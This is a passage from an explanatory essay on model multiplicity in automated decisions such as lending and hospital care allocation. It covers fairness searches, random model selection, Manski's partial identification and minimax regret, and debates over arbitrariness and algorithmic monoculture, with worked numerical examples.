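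A search may still miss the fairest option. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, simulated a hospital with 250 places in a care programme for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. They used four methods to generate good models, with hundreds from each. Even in the fairest selection from these models, the Black patients had 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than the White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Other selections would have included just as many qualified patients without this gap, but Jain and colleagues could identify them only because they knew who would become ill. A real hospital wouldn't know this, so it would need better information about its patients as well as more models.

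The same freedom also lets a developer choose a model that merely looks fair. Black, Raghavan and Barocas describe two credit models with identical predictions, one of which appears to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A developer could replace the first with the second without changing any decisions.

A search for fair models can also mislead an honest developer. Suppose 50 models each have a true gap of five percentage points, approving 80% of one group and 75% of another. With 500 test applicants from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about 2.6 points. If the measurements were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about six points too low on average, so the model chosen for it would seem to have no gap. Real models tested on the same people make similar errors, which weakens the effect, but the developer still needs fresh data to check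 the chosen model.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest that developers adopt a "meta-rule", a written list of requirements for an acceptable model and the reasons for each. A lender might require 95% accuracy, only recent banking records as inputs, and nearly equal approval rates for good borrowers in every group. The developer would also record how much limits on time and money restricted the search for models. This makes a self-serving choice of model harder to hide, but only if the developer writes the rule before seeing which model it would select.

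### Leaving the choice to chance

Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody has considered, from a random one, which someone has deliberately left to chance. A developer can pick one good model at random and use it for everyone, or pick again for each person.

They recommend drawing a model at random each time for frequent decisions with low stakes. If 70% of the good models predict that someone prefers advertisements for credit cards and 30% predict that they prefer advertisements for cars, the website can show the two kinds in those proportions. Drawing at random can be less accurate than a majority vote, which matters for more serious decisions. Suppose 70% of the models would approve an applicant, and approval is the right decision for 70% of such applicants. A majority vote is right 70% of the time, but a randomly drawn model is right only 0.7 × 0.7 +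 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

Drawing one model at random and using it for everyone avoids this loss. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest that competing employers and lenders each do this, so that an applicant whom one firm refuses may succeed at another. How much this helps depends on how often the good models disagree. In the hospital simulation, a typical good model gave about 218 of the 250 places to qualified patients and left out about 32% of those who qualified. Between 15% and 30% of qualified patients didn't get a place from any model, depending on how Jain and colleagues generated the models. So roughly half to nearly all of the qualified patients whom a typical model left out wouldn't have got a place from any of the others.

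A weighted lottery could give these patients a chance. The hospital would offer places at random, with better odds for people with higher predicted need. Jain and colleagues see a case for this because people with equal claims deserve equal chances. However, the hospital would probably fill fewer places with qualified patients, since it would sometimes choose people with low predicted need over people with high predicted need. A lender that ran such a lottery would benefit by learning how some of the applicants it normally refuses would repay.

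### Keeping the whole set of models

Some philosophers doubt that scientists should look for a single model. Veit (2019) argues in *Model Pluralism* that for almost any aspect of a phenomenon, scientists need several models to achieve a given goal. But a lender or government that accepts this still has to decide what to do when the models conflict. Manski offers a way to decide without first choosing a model.

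One approach starts from partial identification, a situation in which data and credible assumptions can only narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. Nobody knows whether the other 400 would have repaid. If the lender had approved everyone, between 540 and 940 would have repaid, so the repayment rate for all applicants lies between 54% and 94%. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, because the new records will also lack repayment outcomes for rejected applicants.

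Assumptions can narrow the range of possible repayment rates among all applicants. If the refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as the others, the overall rate is 90%, but the lender refused them because it expected them to repay less often. If the lender assumes only that they would have repaid at no higher a rate, the range is 54% to 90%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

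Several imprecise sources can be quite informative together. Manski imagines three doctors whose records put the survival rate for a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all their patients, it must lie in all three ranges and therefore between 50% and 60%.

Manski applies the approach to climate models, which several dozen research groups have built. The models share the same basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they approximate them. Scientists have not been able to identify a best model from records of past climate. Studies usually combine the results of whichever models the groups submit into one forecast. In 2021, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed keeping every credible model's forecast and choosing a policy on the basis that any of them might be right. They used an economic model to compare the cost of cutting emissions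 with the damage from warming, and applied a decision rule called minimax regret.

### Three rules for one decision

Suppose the lender is considering a new type of loan. If it offers the loan, it will gain 10 units if model A is right and lose 6 if model B is right. If it doesn't, it will gain and lose nothing. Regret is the difference between what the lender gets and the most it could have got had it known which model was right.

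| | A is right | B is right | Worst result | Worst regret | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the loan | +10 | −6 | −6 | 6 | +2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is best, which here is doing nothing. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is offering the loan. Maximising the equally weighted average result also favours offering the loan.

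The lender can now act without deciding which model is right, but the choice of rule is ambiguous instead. The average depends on the weights. The loan is the better option only if A has more than a 6/16 (37.5%) chance of being right, and the data don't determine that probability. Maximin needs no weights but ignores the possible gain, so the lender would do nothing even if the loan could earn 1,000 units. It also gives a single pessimistic model great influence, just as the lowest-risk policy for Catalan prisoners lets a single favourable model decide the outcome.

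Minimax regret avoids both problems, but adding an option can change which of the existing options it selects. Suppose the lender gets a third option, which gains 8 if B is right and loses 20 if A is right. The worst regret is then 14 for offering the loan, 10 for doing nothing and 30 for the new option. The rule now selects doing nothing instead of offering the loan, although the lender has learned nothing new about the loan.

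Sometimes the lender can offer the loan in only some of its branches. If it offers the loan in 62.5% of them, its regret is 3.75 whichever model is right. Manski recommends considering such mixtures because they limit both kinds of mistake. But the lender then treats similar applicants differently depending on where they live.

Manski accepts that none of these rules can show that a decision is optimal, and claims only that it can be reasonable. Someone who accepted one model and rejected the others could make a stronger claim, but a fragile one. The approach also leaves scientists to say which models are credible and society to decide which outcomes matter. The lender still has to choose between rules, which means deciding how to deal with possible losses, and can explain that choice openly.

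### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A lender with a poor method of choosing borrowers harms its own business, but it has no general duty to applicants to run that business well. The exceptions are decisions that violate some other right, such as the right not to face racial discrimination. They think the moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm and so shut the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such an algorithm as a severe bottleneck, a point that people must pass through to reach many different opportunities.

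Part of the dispute is about what "arbitrary" means. Creel and Hellman use it for decisions that don't serve the decision-maker's purposes. Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, therefore hold that a model from the set of good ones can't be arbitrary. Most other researchers call a decision arbitrary if an equally good model would have reversed it. An applicant can therefore have grounds to complain that a decision was arbitrary in the second sense even if it wasn't in the first.

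Black, Raghavan and Barocas reply that US credit law seems to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not applicants can go elsewhere. It requires reasonable procedures to keep credit reports accurate and requires lenders to give reasons for refusals. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. Legal scholars took this as a sign of arbitrariness. But the same variation protects people from being refused everywhere, so the figure doesn't settle the dispute.

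Lockfisch and colleagues have a stronger case in medicine. Patients arguably have a right to consistent treatment based on evidence, and it is hard to see how they could give informed consent to a diagnosis that depends on a random seed. Doctors also have duties to patients that lenders don't have to applicants. A right to consistent treatment is compatible with Creel and Hellman's view, which allows for other rights.

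*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the claim that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. The candidate who comes second at one firm can get the job at the next, even if both use the same ranking. A shared algorithm is also not always more likely to exclude an entire social group. It certainly will if every available algorithm puts all members of some group last. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but several different ones could through an unlucky combination of rankings.

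This reply also weakens the evidence from Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, which counted interviews, not jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is often of little benefit to someone who doesn't get a job.

The reply works less well for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed. In the earlier example, models A and B each refused 60 good borrowers, but only 20 were refused by both. If two lenders both use A, 60 good borrowers can't get a loan from either, but if one lender uses A and the other uses B, only 20 can't. Using different models also has a drawback, since each lender will receive applications from future defaulters whom the other has correctly refused.

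Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm alone. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other, and one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's reviewer ranks her first 50% of the time, while an algorithm ranks her first 55% of the time. When either doesn't rank her first, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss her only when it ranks her last, so one of them hires her 77.5% of the time. If the firms instead use their own reviewers, who make independent mistakes and treat the other two candidates alike, one of them hires her about 81% of the time.

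The firms could avoid the loss by combining their methods into one shared ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan show that such an ensemble can do at least as well as separate algorithms, though they doubt whether firms could build one in practice.

Researchers also disagree about how similar current models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used to show that language models share many errors. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared. But this method can mistake shared flaws for hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarities appeared only when more varied models were added. If every lender refuses an applicant because their models share a flaw, a greater variety of models could help her, but it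 would do little if her application is hard for any model to judge.
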